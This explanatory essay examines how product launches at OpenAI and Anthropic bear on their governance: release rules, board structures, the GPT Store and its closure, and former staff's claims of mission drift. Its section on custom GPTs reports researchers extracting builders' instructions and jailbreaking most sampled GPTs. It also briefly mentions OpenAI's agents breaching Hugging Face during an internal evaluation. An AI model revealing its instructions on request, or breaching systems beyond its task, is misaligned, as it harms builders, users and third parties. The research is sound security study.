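# How commercial product launches by AI labs affect their governance

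## How an AI lab launches a product and who oversees it

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Both started with a purpose other than profit. OpenAI's founders wanted to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can, "benefits all of humanity". Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which has committed to developing powerful AI responsibly. Today both companies earn their money from products such as chatbots and coding tools, and lately from agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People inside and outside the two companies have argued for years about how selling these products affects their governance.

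Governance means the rules, bodies and people that decide what a lab may do and hold its managers to account. A product launch means making a model, or a service built on one, available to customers or the public. Training a model or using it only inside the company is not a launch, though OpenAI now has safety rules for those stages too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a model's life as running from research through internal deployment to external deployment, and a launch starts that last stage.

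### From trained model to public release

OpenAI has published its rules for what happens after it trains a new model and wants to build a product on it. Such a product might be an assistant that reads a customer's email, plans a trip and pays for it. The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Other teams, under other policies, handle failures such as the assistant booking the wrong flight or leaking somebody's email.

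A launch starts with the product team, which decides what the assistant will do, who can buy it and when it should be ready. The framework does not require a safety body's permission for any of these decisions, or set a minimum length for the testing that follows.

The next step is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that earlier safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model (one at the edge of what the company can build) that OpenAI plans to release to outsiders, so the travel assistant is covered if it runs on one. If the team had built it on last year's model, coverage would depend on whether the new features were significant enough to make the old safety reports "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases.

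Testers then run automated evaluations in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model after release. If the automated scores leave doubt, the panel can ask for a "deep dive", which may include third-party laboratory studies or attempts by experts to break the model. The testers write up their findings in a Capabilities Report but don't make any decisions.

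*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders now do some of the checking too. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on its premises (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

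The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. If the travel assistant's model is good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to rate High for cybersecurity, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or check customers' identities. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, and how much risk remains. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more restricted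 release.

All of these are recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". An earlier arrangement was stricter on paper. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its biggest backer, which had to approve any model above a certain capability level before either company released it.

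The board of directors is only informed of an ordinary launch. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. The board can reverse a decision and the committee can halt releases, but a launch can go ahead without a vote. If the travel assistant ran on an older model, it might never come up at a committee meeting.

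Customers are the last to learn the details of a model's tests and safeguards, which OpenAI publishes at launch, usually in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, restates this practice. Its threshold for serious harm (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but the document refers readers back to that framework for who decides about a release.

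OpenAI is changing these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considers its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. The existing version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity.

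### What a board is for

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company's managers. It hires and can fire the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions, and is supposed to notice when something is going wrong. Most directors have other jobs. They meet occasionally and rely heavily on what managers show them, which matters a lot when they review a model's test results.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A director who wanted to reject a legal, profitable product for the good of the world would have to explain how that served shareholders in the long run. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. The directors may, and sometimes must, give up profit for that purpose. OpenAI's board owed its loyalty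 to a charitable purpose when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though he returned within days.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and of other people the business affects. The law largely lets directors decide how much weight to give each, so they may put the mission well ahead of profit or strike a balance that an outsider could hardly distinguish from an ordinary company's. The company's priorities therefore depend heavily on who appoints the directors.

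OpenAI's version is stricter for safety and security decisions. In these, directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the company's original restructuring plan. A decision about prices or advertising would presumably fall under the looser, ordinary balance, unless somebody could show that it was also a safety decision.

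### How OpenAI and Anthropic are set up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, of which only about $133 million had arrived by 2021. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors' profits were capped at a fixed multiple of what they put in, at most 100 times, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to change this arrangement because, according to its *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, investors "need conventional equity" at the scale of money it now needed. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, but the version it announced on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, kept the nonprofit in control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and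 the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. It initially held 26% of the shares, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors, and all of them now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. But the two boards had nearly the same members. Of the Foundation's eight directors at the time, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, did not also sit on the Group's board.

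Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent, and its shares began trading in November 2026. Unusually, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that the trust must get regular briefings and may request an outside review of those reports. It is less clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin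 Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board.

### Three things people call a launch

A lab can release a new model, release a new product built on an existing model, or change how it makes money. News coverage tends to call each of these a launch, and arguments about whether a lab has changed its priorities often confuse them.

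OpenAI's procedure best fits the launch of a new model, which brings new capabilities. For example, Astra's own abilities triggered the Critical rating and the demand for stronger safeguards, regardless of which product the model ended up in.

A new product on an existing model leaves the model's abilities more or less unchanged, but it changes who uses them, how many people do, and what the model can connect to. One example is the GPT Store, which OpenAI announced in November 2023 and opened in January 2024. It is a marketplace for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with instructions, files and connected tools, without writing code or retraining anything. Under the 2025 rules, such a product gets a fresh review only if it changes the conditions of use enough to make the old reports inapplicable. Even a model that OpenAI retrains for a new purpose ordinarily needs no extra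 measures if the original fell below the High threshold and nobody has reason to expect a big jump in ability. This is a reasonable way to avoid testing the same thing twice, but it also means that a product can reach millions of people based on a review done for a different product. None of these rules existed when OpenAI announced the GPT Store, since the first version of the Preparedness Framework came out a month later.

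A lab can change its business model without any new technology, for example by putting advertising into a chatbot or sharing revenue with the people who build on its platform. Neither is among the framework's examples of releases that OpenAI has to review. The worry about advertising is that a company which earns money from attention has a reason to hold on to users and influence them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's 2026 document covers harmful manipulation, but this means things like election interference, which the company expects to handle mostly by monitoring after release. So a change that could matter a great deal to investors, and to the company's incentives for years, may go through none of the steps that the travel assistant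 did.

One announcement can combine several of these. The GPT Store, for example, was a product built on an existing model, and it came with a promise to share revenue with builders. Distinguishing them makes it easier to judge what a launch is evidence of. Advertising in a chatbot is little evidence of how well the company tests its models for cyberattacks, and a thorough system card does not address concerns about advertising.

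### Where the disagreement lies

Some critics see launches as a sign of mission drift, in which an organisation's money, staff and attention gradually move away from its stated purpose. Defenders of the labs reply that launches serve the mission, because sales pay for the research and because releasing systems in steps, which they call iterative deployment, shows what needs fixing before more powerful systems arrive. Others blame boards and trustees rather than commerce, arguing that these overseers are too weak or too poorly informed to check any risky decision, commercial or not.

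These views differ on four questions of fact: whether the GPT Store launch led to Altman's removal, whether launch dates cut safety review short, whether a board or a trust can stop a launch in practice, and whether investors' expectations leave directors free to use their powers.

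## What app stores and customisable models add to a lab's duties

Customers made most of the entries in OpenAI's GPT Store, which gave the company duties it doesn't have when it sells its own chatbot. It had to find and remove entries that broke its rules, decide who could publish, protect what builders and users typed or uploaded, and pay builders the share of revenue it had promised them. It also had to keep the store working for people whose businesses relied on it. How hard these duties are to meet depends partly on how much of the model an outsider can change.

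### How a custom GPT works

Suppose a small travel agency wants a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, for its clients. The agency writes instructions in ordinary language, perhaps telling the GPT to suggest trains for any journey under five hours. It can upload files for the GPT to consult, like a price list and a guide to visa rules, and switch on tools such as web search. It can also connect the GPT to outside services through apps, which the user connects, or actions, which the builder defines. A single GPT can't use both, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. An action is a written description of a web service, including the information ChatGPT has to send it.

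None of this changes the model itself. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, write the reply of a custom GPT as

r = f_θ(p ⊕ q)

where q is the user's question, p is the builder's instructions, and ⊕ means that the system joins the two into one text. The model is f, and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training sets. All custom GPTs that run on the same model share the same θ and differ only in p and in the files and services attached to them.

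When a client asks for a flight from Vienna to Lisbon, the model first determines whether the request requires an outside service. If it does, the model picks the matching action based on the descriptions, turns the request into a structured message for the agency's server, and writes its answer using the server's response.

The model receives the builder's instructions and the user's requests as one text, with nothing firmly separating them, so a user can often get a GPT to ignore or reveal its instructions. If a GPT connects to several services through actions, the descriptions of those actions are in the same text, so a badly or maliciously written description may cause one service to receive information that the user meant for another.

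Fine-tuning, which means retraining a model on a customer's data, changes the model's weights, θ. The agency would supply example conversations, and OpenAI would continue training the model on them to produce a private version with different weights. Because the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on its weights, retraining can weaken it. Labs generally screen the examples, test the retrained model before the customer can use it, and monitor its use afterwards. Screening can miss problems because even harmless examples sometimes weaken refusals. Fine-tuning takes more work to oversee than a custom GPT because each customer gets weights that nobody has tested before.

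OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models. Most outsiders will then be able to customise ChatGPT only by adding text, files and connections.

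### The store opens

OpenAI announced custom GPTs and the GPT Store at its first developer conference, in November 2023. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users by then, according to ITPro's *OpenAI talks a big game with its GPT Store*, so builders could hope for a large audience. They also had reason to be careful. Since March, developers had been writing plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI was now phasing these out in favour of GPTs, though some developers thought the plugins were better. Earlier in the year, an update that let ChatGPT analyse PDFs had already undercut many developers' products.

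OpenAI first planned to open the store that same month, then postponed it to December and finally to January 2024, OODA Loop reported. Altman was removed and returned during the delay.

The store opened on 10 January with fairly light entry requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* asked builders to display their name or verify a website, and to follow the company's usage and branding rules. It also announced a new system of human and automated review, and a way for users to report GPTs. Checking a name or website helps OpenAI trace a builder who causes trouble, but reveals little about whether the GPT is safe.

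The reviewers had many existing GPTs to check. Users had already made more than 3 million, according to the launch announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. Most probably stayed private or unused. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 159,000 active GPTs in the store a few weeks after it opened, and a crawl in March 2024 found 349,000.

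Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, took a random sample from that crawl. About three quarters of the sampled GPTs dated from the two months after the November announcement, so builders had made most of the catalogue before OpenAI's review system was in place or when it had only just started. In May 2024 OpenAI opened the store to people without a subscription, though they could not create GPTs.

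OpenAI's plan to pay builders went badly. It had promised to start a revenue programme in the first quarter of 2024 that would pay builders, at first those in the United States, according to how much people used their GPTs. On the last day of that quarter, a builder complained on the company's forum, in *Does OpenAI keep its promises to the developer community?* (2024), that no details had come. OpenAI was testing payments with a small group. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT Store has Left Some Developers in the Lurch*, which summarises a WIRED report from October 2024, reports that most small developers were still excluded nine months after the store opened, including one whose GPT OpenAI had featured at the launch.

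Some builders put advertisements or affiliate links in their GPTs instead. OpenAI had lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) worried about this in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* because advertising often depends on collecting a lot of user data. A broken promise to builders may therefore have made users' data harder to protect.

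### What researchers found in it

Wu and colleagues then checked what data builders were requesting. In May 2024 they collected 119,274 GPTs, mostly from unofficial lists because OpenAI offered no way to download the catalogue, and the 4,592 actions inside them. Each action has an ordinary-language description of the data it requests, so the researchers could use a language model to sort these descriptions into types without running the actions. A fifth of the actions requested ten or more pieces of data. In 9.1% of GPTs (probably of those with actions, though the paper's wording is unclear), an action requested passwords, access tokens or other credentials, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

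The researchers then compared the actions with their privacy policies. OpenAI would not publish a GPT with actions unless the builder supplied a policy, yet only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected. Nearly half of the actions disclosed more than half of it. These figures suggest that OpenAI paid more attention to whether a policy existed than to its contents. They don't show that anybody misused a password, because Wu and colleagues worked from descriptions of what actions request.

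Wei and colleagues looked at builders' data as well as users'. They sent a set of carefully worded requests to 10,000 GPTs, and 98.8% of the GPTs revealed their builders' instructions. For many builders the instructions are most of the product, and a competitor who has them can copy the product in minutes. The researchers found 119 pairs of GPTs with nearly identical instructions, including two pairs in which different builders had used the same text.

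Of the 1,568 GPTs with outside services, 738, or 47%, collected the queries that people typed. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because a flight search can't work without the query, and Wei and colleagues found only eight GPTs that collected personal details they didn't need. The risk is that people type private information into chatbots, and OpenAI has no control over it once it reaches someone else's server.

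Ogundoyin and colleagues tested 14,904 custom GPTs against seven kinds of attack, such as requests for phishing messages or malicious code. More than 95% lacked adequate protection by the researchers' standard, and 31% failed all seven tests. Popular GPTs were not reliably safer than obscure ones. The same prompts worked less often on eight of OpenAI's own models, although these had some of the same weaknesses.

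That comparison suggests that safety tests of a model can make the products built on it look safer than they are, because a builder's instructions can make the model more permissive without changing its weights. But phishing is far less serious than the deaths of thousands of people that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses, and someone who wants a phishing email has other ways to get one. OpenAI has since retired most of the models in the comparison, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

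It is harder to establish how much of the store broke OpenAI's content rules. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs and found some clear violations, including a GPT that helped with gambling. It also found signs that somebody was using automated accounts to push a GPT up the rankings. The researchers had selected GPTs with features linked to security risks, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common violations were overall.

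OpenAI still leaves much of the checking of outside services to users. According to its current help page, the company doesn't audit how those services use or store data, and it advises people to use only the ones they trust. Builders cannot read the conversations that people have with their GPTs. For large organisations, OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes more controls. Administrators can block GPTs made by outsiders or approve them one by one, and can limit which web domains their own GPTs' actions may contact. These controls are sensible, but they leave the work to the customer and don't help people using free accounts at home.

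### From GPTs to apps and plugins

In October 2025 OpenAI began offering apps inside ChatGPT. These let a company run its own service within a conversation, so a user can search for a hotel, for example, without leaving the chat. Apps did much of what GPTs with actions had done.

By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create custom GPTs, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). The post was mainly about a GPT that had stopped handling data properly after OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 model. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one, so a builder's product can change or break without the builder doing anything.

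OpenAI then announced in September that it would retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and replace them with a new kind of plugin. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) describes these plugins as packages of reusable instructions (called skills), reference files and connections to outside tools. They work in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

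Workspaces that meet US government security requirements, and Enterprise customers with an approved deferral, can keep their GPTs longer, into 2027. In late October OpenAI gave their deadline as 11 February, but Januschewsky, who read the company's FAQ on 7 December, reports that it is now 28 February.

The move is easy for a simple GPT. Januschewsky explains that instructions, files and connected apps carry over, but actions, the chosen model, the sharing settings and the public link don't. The travel agency would keep its price list but have to rebuild the connection to its booking system. Each new plugin also starts out private, so the agency's clients would lose access until the agency shared it with them. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns users of public GPTs that they may not get access to the replacement.

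### Is a store hard to withdraw?

OpenAI is closing this platform less than three years after opening it, despite the worry that a lab can't easily close a platform once many people depend on it. It notified Enterprise administrators on 11 September, three months before the standard deadline. OpenAI gives developers who pay to use a generally available model at least six months' notice before withdrawing it, unless safety or legal problems require it to act faster.

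Other companies have also planned to drop similar products. Microsoft planned to remove its GPT builder from its Copilot Pro subscription in July 2024, according to *GPT Builder to be removed from Copilot Pro in July*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* reports that Google will retire Gems, its version of custom GPTs, from March 2027.

A lab can close a store, and the builders can't do much about it, so the simple form of the worry is wrong. But this store may have been unusually easy to close because it had disappointed people. VentureBeat reported that, when the store opened, many compared it with Apple's App Store, where developers set their own prices and Apple takes a share of the sales. Few GPT builders ever got a share of revenue from OpenAI, so few had that income to lose. If thousands of firms had earned a living there, they would have had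 more reason to fight the closure, and OpenAI would have had more money to give up.

Ordinary users can put up more resistance than builders. OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because some paying users complained. The complaints delayed the withdrawal by about six months, until OpenAI retired the model again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Business customers could keep using it inside their custom GPTs until 3 April.

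Although OpenAI is retiring GPTs, it has let outsiders extend ChatGPT continuously since 2023, first through plugins, then through GPTs, and now through apps and new plugins. It therefore still has duties to builders and users. Some of these duties get heavier, because a faulty connection does more harm when an agent can act on it than when a chatbot only answers questions. OpenAI seems to vet the new plugins more strictly than it vetted GPTs. Publishing a plugin appears to involve an identity check, a scan and an approval.

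The main safety question is whether a lab could shut down a platform within days if it turned out to be dangerous. The end of custom GPTs is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI planned it months ahead, had a replacement ready, and still gave some of its large customers extra time, none of which would be possible in an emergency.

### Which of these duties reach a board

Product staff handle most of this work. A GPT that asks for passwords or copies a competitor's instructions does far too little harm to fall under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Staff decide whether to remove it, how to check builders, and whom to invite into a payment trial.

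Directors have some responsibility here, though it comes more from ordinary company law than from AI safety rules. OpenAI's business is a Delaware company, and Delaware expects directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system that alerts them to the company's central legal risks. A pattern of outside services collecting ChatGPT users' credentials might count as such a risk, because it could lead to regulatory action and lawsuits, but one bad GPT would not. Boards also commonly discuss big changes of strategy, and opening a marketplace is arguably one, but managers have a lot of influence over how much detail the directors see.

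A platform could also come to the board's attention through safety review. If new plugins gave an agent abilities that meant the earlier safety reports no longer applied, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to consider it again, and the board's safety committee might hear about it. Staff would have to notice the change first, which is harder with a store than with a new model that the company releases all at once on a date it chooses. Outsiders change a store through thousands of small additions, and hardly any of them would look worth reporting to a director.

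To keep track of this, a board would need regular figures, such as how many entries staff had removed, how long that took, and how many connected services broke the rules on data. Wu and colleagues had to piece together a catalogue from 13 websites to estimate the last figure in 2024. OpenAI could produce it far more easily, but its published safety rules don't require anyone to show it to the directors.

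## The case that launches show a shift in priorities

Every duty that comes with running a store takes staff time. An engineer who builds a tool for catching bad entries has less time to study how to control a more powerful model. OpenAI's critics, several of whom used to work there, base their case on such trade-offs.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the limits on a lab's computing power, skilled staff and leadership attention. A chip being used to serve customers can't run a safety experiment at the same time. Labs can buy more chips and hire more people over time, but a chief executive's time is fixed.

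Launches show outsiders where some of a lab's resources have gone, because staff spent time building, testing and arguing for each product. Outsiders rarely see how a lab divides up its chips, and a lab can write whatever it likes in its mission statement.

Each successful launch also makes the next one more likely. Customers want new features and complain when the company removes old ones. The company hires salespeople and product managers, who compete with researchers for chips and for the chief executive's time. Each of their requests may be reasonable. A safety team has no customers, so nobody outside the company is waiting for its results by a set date.

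Critics see a long run of launches as evidence of mission drift. They don't need to assume greed or dishonesty, because priorities can shift through hundreds of sensible decisions whose combined effect nobody reviews. Labs therefore can't easily rebut the argument with sincere statements about their mission.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring how a lab divides its resources from what it launches. A launch shows that some effort went into a product, but not how much, or what the safety teams received that year. Custom GPTs ran on a model OpenAI already had, so they were probably cheap to build compared with training a new one. To demonstrate drift, a critic would need to know what share of chips and staff went to safety at two different dates. The claim that commercial success reinforces itself also has mixed support. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back when users complained, but it is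 also closing custom GPTs. Critics therefore rely heavily on former staff and directors, who saw things that outsiders can't infer from a product.

### Computing power and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. He resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. In posts that Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quotes his complaint that for months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

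When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Lawfare notes that this was a substantial promise from a company whose main expense is computing. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

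If the *New Yorker*'s figure is right, it is some of the critics' best evidence, because it lets readers compare the computing power OpenAI promised for safety with what it provided. It doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the pledge was for work on controlling very capable AI, which other teams could also do, and its four years run until the middle of 2027. But a team that expected a fifth of the computing power and got a fiftieth had good reason to feel misled.

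The figure also doesn't show where the chips went instead. Some surely served ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI also needs huge amounts of computing power to train new models, and a lab with no customers might still withhold chips from its safety team so it could train a bigger model sooner. Leike blamed products, and he was well placed to know, but the numbers alone don't show that he was right.

Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then promised rigorous testing and careful thought at every step in a longer statement. OpenAI said it would spread the team's remaining members across its research groups. None of this addressed the complaint about computing power, which OpenAI could have answered by giving a figure. Altman's later comments to the *New Yorker* were hardly more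 reassuring. According to Tech Brew, he said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Leike's evidence doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, which is the inference Lawfare says critics drew. A company could take the risk seriously but think that Leike's research was a poor way to reduce it, or that the work belonged inside the teams that build models. Within weeks, Leike moved to Anthropic, which also sells AI products, so he evidently didn't think that selling them ruled out serious safety work.

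### From research lab to product company

In an article in *The Economist* later that May, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed Altman in 2023, wrote that OpenAI's experience had taught them "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They saw Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff as bad signs for the company, and they wanted governments to regulate AI labs. Their article was more about profit in general than about launches, but it supports the critics' claim that commercial success creates pressure that a company's own rules can't withstand.

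Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine a few days later. They said a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the reason for Altman's removal. They also said they had found Altman forthcoming, and pointed to the board's new safety committee. The review's finding helps explain the 2023 removal, but Taylor and Summers said much less about whether profit weakens a lab's governance over time. The review is also hard to check because, according to Tech Brew, it never produced a written report.

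Rosie Campbell's evidence covers a longer period. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, including on its AGI Readiness team, which considered the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she told the court that when she joined, people commonly talked about safety and the company was very focused on research, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization".

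Campbell's sworn testimony is almost a description of mission drift. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI dissolved both her team and Superalignment, and that she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Her testimony matches what she said when she left. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that her reasons included the end of her team and the departure of Miles Brundage, a colleague who advised OpenAI on readiness. Brundage thought he could be more effective outside the company.

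Her impression of the company's culture is harder to weigh. OpenAI grew enormously while she was there, and most of the people it hired would have worked on products or on running a larger company. So safety could have become a smaller part of everyday conversation even if more people were working on it. Closing two safety teams in one year is better evidence of a shift in priorities, although OpenAI offered their members other jobs and might say it had only reorganised the work.

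When OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell, they asked about the cost of AI development, and she acknowledged that OpenAI probably needed significant funding. According to The Mendocino Voice, she accepted that commercial AI products required large amounts of computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She and OpenAI disagree about what the mission is. If it requires OpenAI to build the most powerful AI itself, the company needs so much money that probably only products and investors can supply it, but much of the commercial growth was optional if a smaller lab could serve the mission through safety research.

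### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, first with US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years there, resigned and explained why in the *New York Times*. According to Tech Brew (2026), she described what people have told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs as an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had also made promises to its users before advertising became its business.

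OpenAI says it labels the advertisements and doesn't let them influence ChatGPT's replies. When it announced the test, it also said it wouldn't sell people's conversations to advertisers, and that advertising would help it offer ChatGPT to people who can't pay for it. Hitzig expected OpenAI to break these promises later, because it was building an "economic engine" that would give it strong reasons to. She didn't accuse the company of having already broken them, and she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself.

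Less than a year of advertising is too little to test that prediction, but the prediction gives the critics' argument a clear mechanism. Once advertising pays for a large part of a service, the company employs people whose job is to sell more ads, and it can see how much revenue it loses by keeping advertisers away from users' most private conversations. Removing the rule that keeps them away might also look like a small product decision at the time. The Preparedness Framework offers little protection here because it doesn't cover advertising.

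In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort and said that he hated ads, a remark that *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) mentions alongside Hitzig's resignation. Less than two years later, OpenAI was testing ads. Altman may have decided that free access for hundreds of millions of people was worth the drawbacks, but a company that adopts what its chief executive had called a last resort is probably under more financial pressure than before.

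Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, also left his company that month. In a letter reported by Tech Brew, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma didn't tie these pressures to a particular product, so his letter is weak evidence about launches, but it suggests that the problem may not be limited to OpenAI.

### One launch after another

David Robinson probably saw more launches up close than any of the others. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in autumn 2026, and in October *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from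 one launch to the next" without the care he believes it needs.

Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, in which OpenAI fixes problems after release. He argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, where a company has to show that a design is safe before anyone depends on it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, which fits the idea that priorities can drift without anyone meaning them to.

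It is less clear that products are the cause. In one of Robinson's examples, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during an internal security evaluation, so no customer was waiting for the result and no product team had set a deadline. The breach is strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't careful enough, but a lab that sold nothing and was racing to build the most capable model could have made the same mistake.

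An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. If it does this often, that is good evidence against drift, because holding back a finished model is expensive. The spokesperson gave no examples and did not address Robinson's complaint about the launches that go ahead.

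### What makes a signal costly

Outsiders who read launches as evidence of a lab's intentions face a problem that scholars of international relations have studied for decades. Governments say they want peace whether or not they do, so their rivals look for actions that a government with other plans would lose too much by taking. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI. Toner was also a director of OpenAI at the time, though she wrote the paper as a CSET researcher.

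A costly signal, in the definition CSET uses, is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. The paper describes four ways to create that price:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power is a good example.
- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, for instance by building expensive facilities for testing models.
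- *Installment costs* fall due later, as when a company agrees to years of outside checks.
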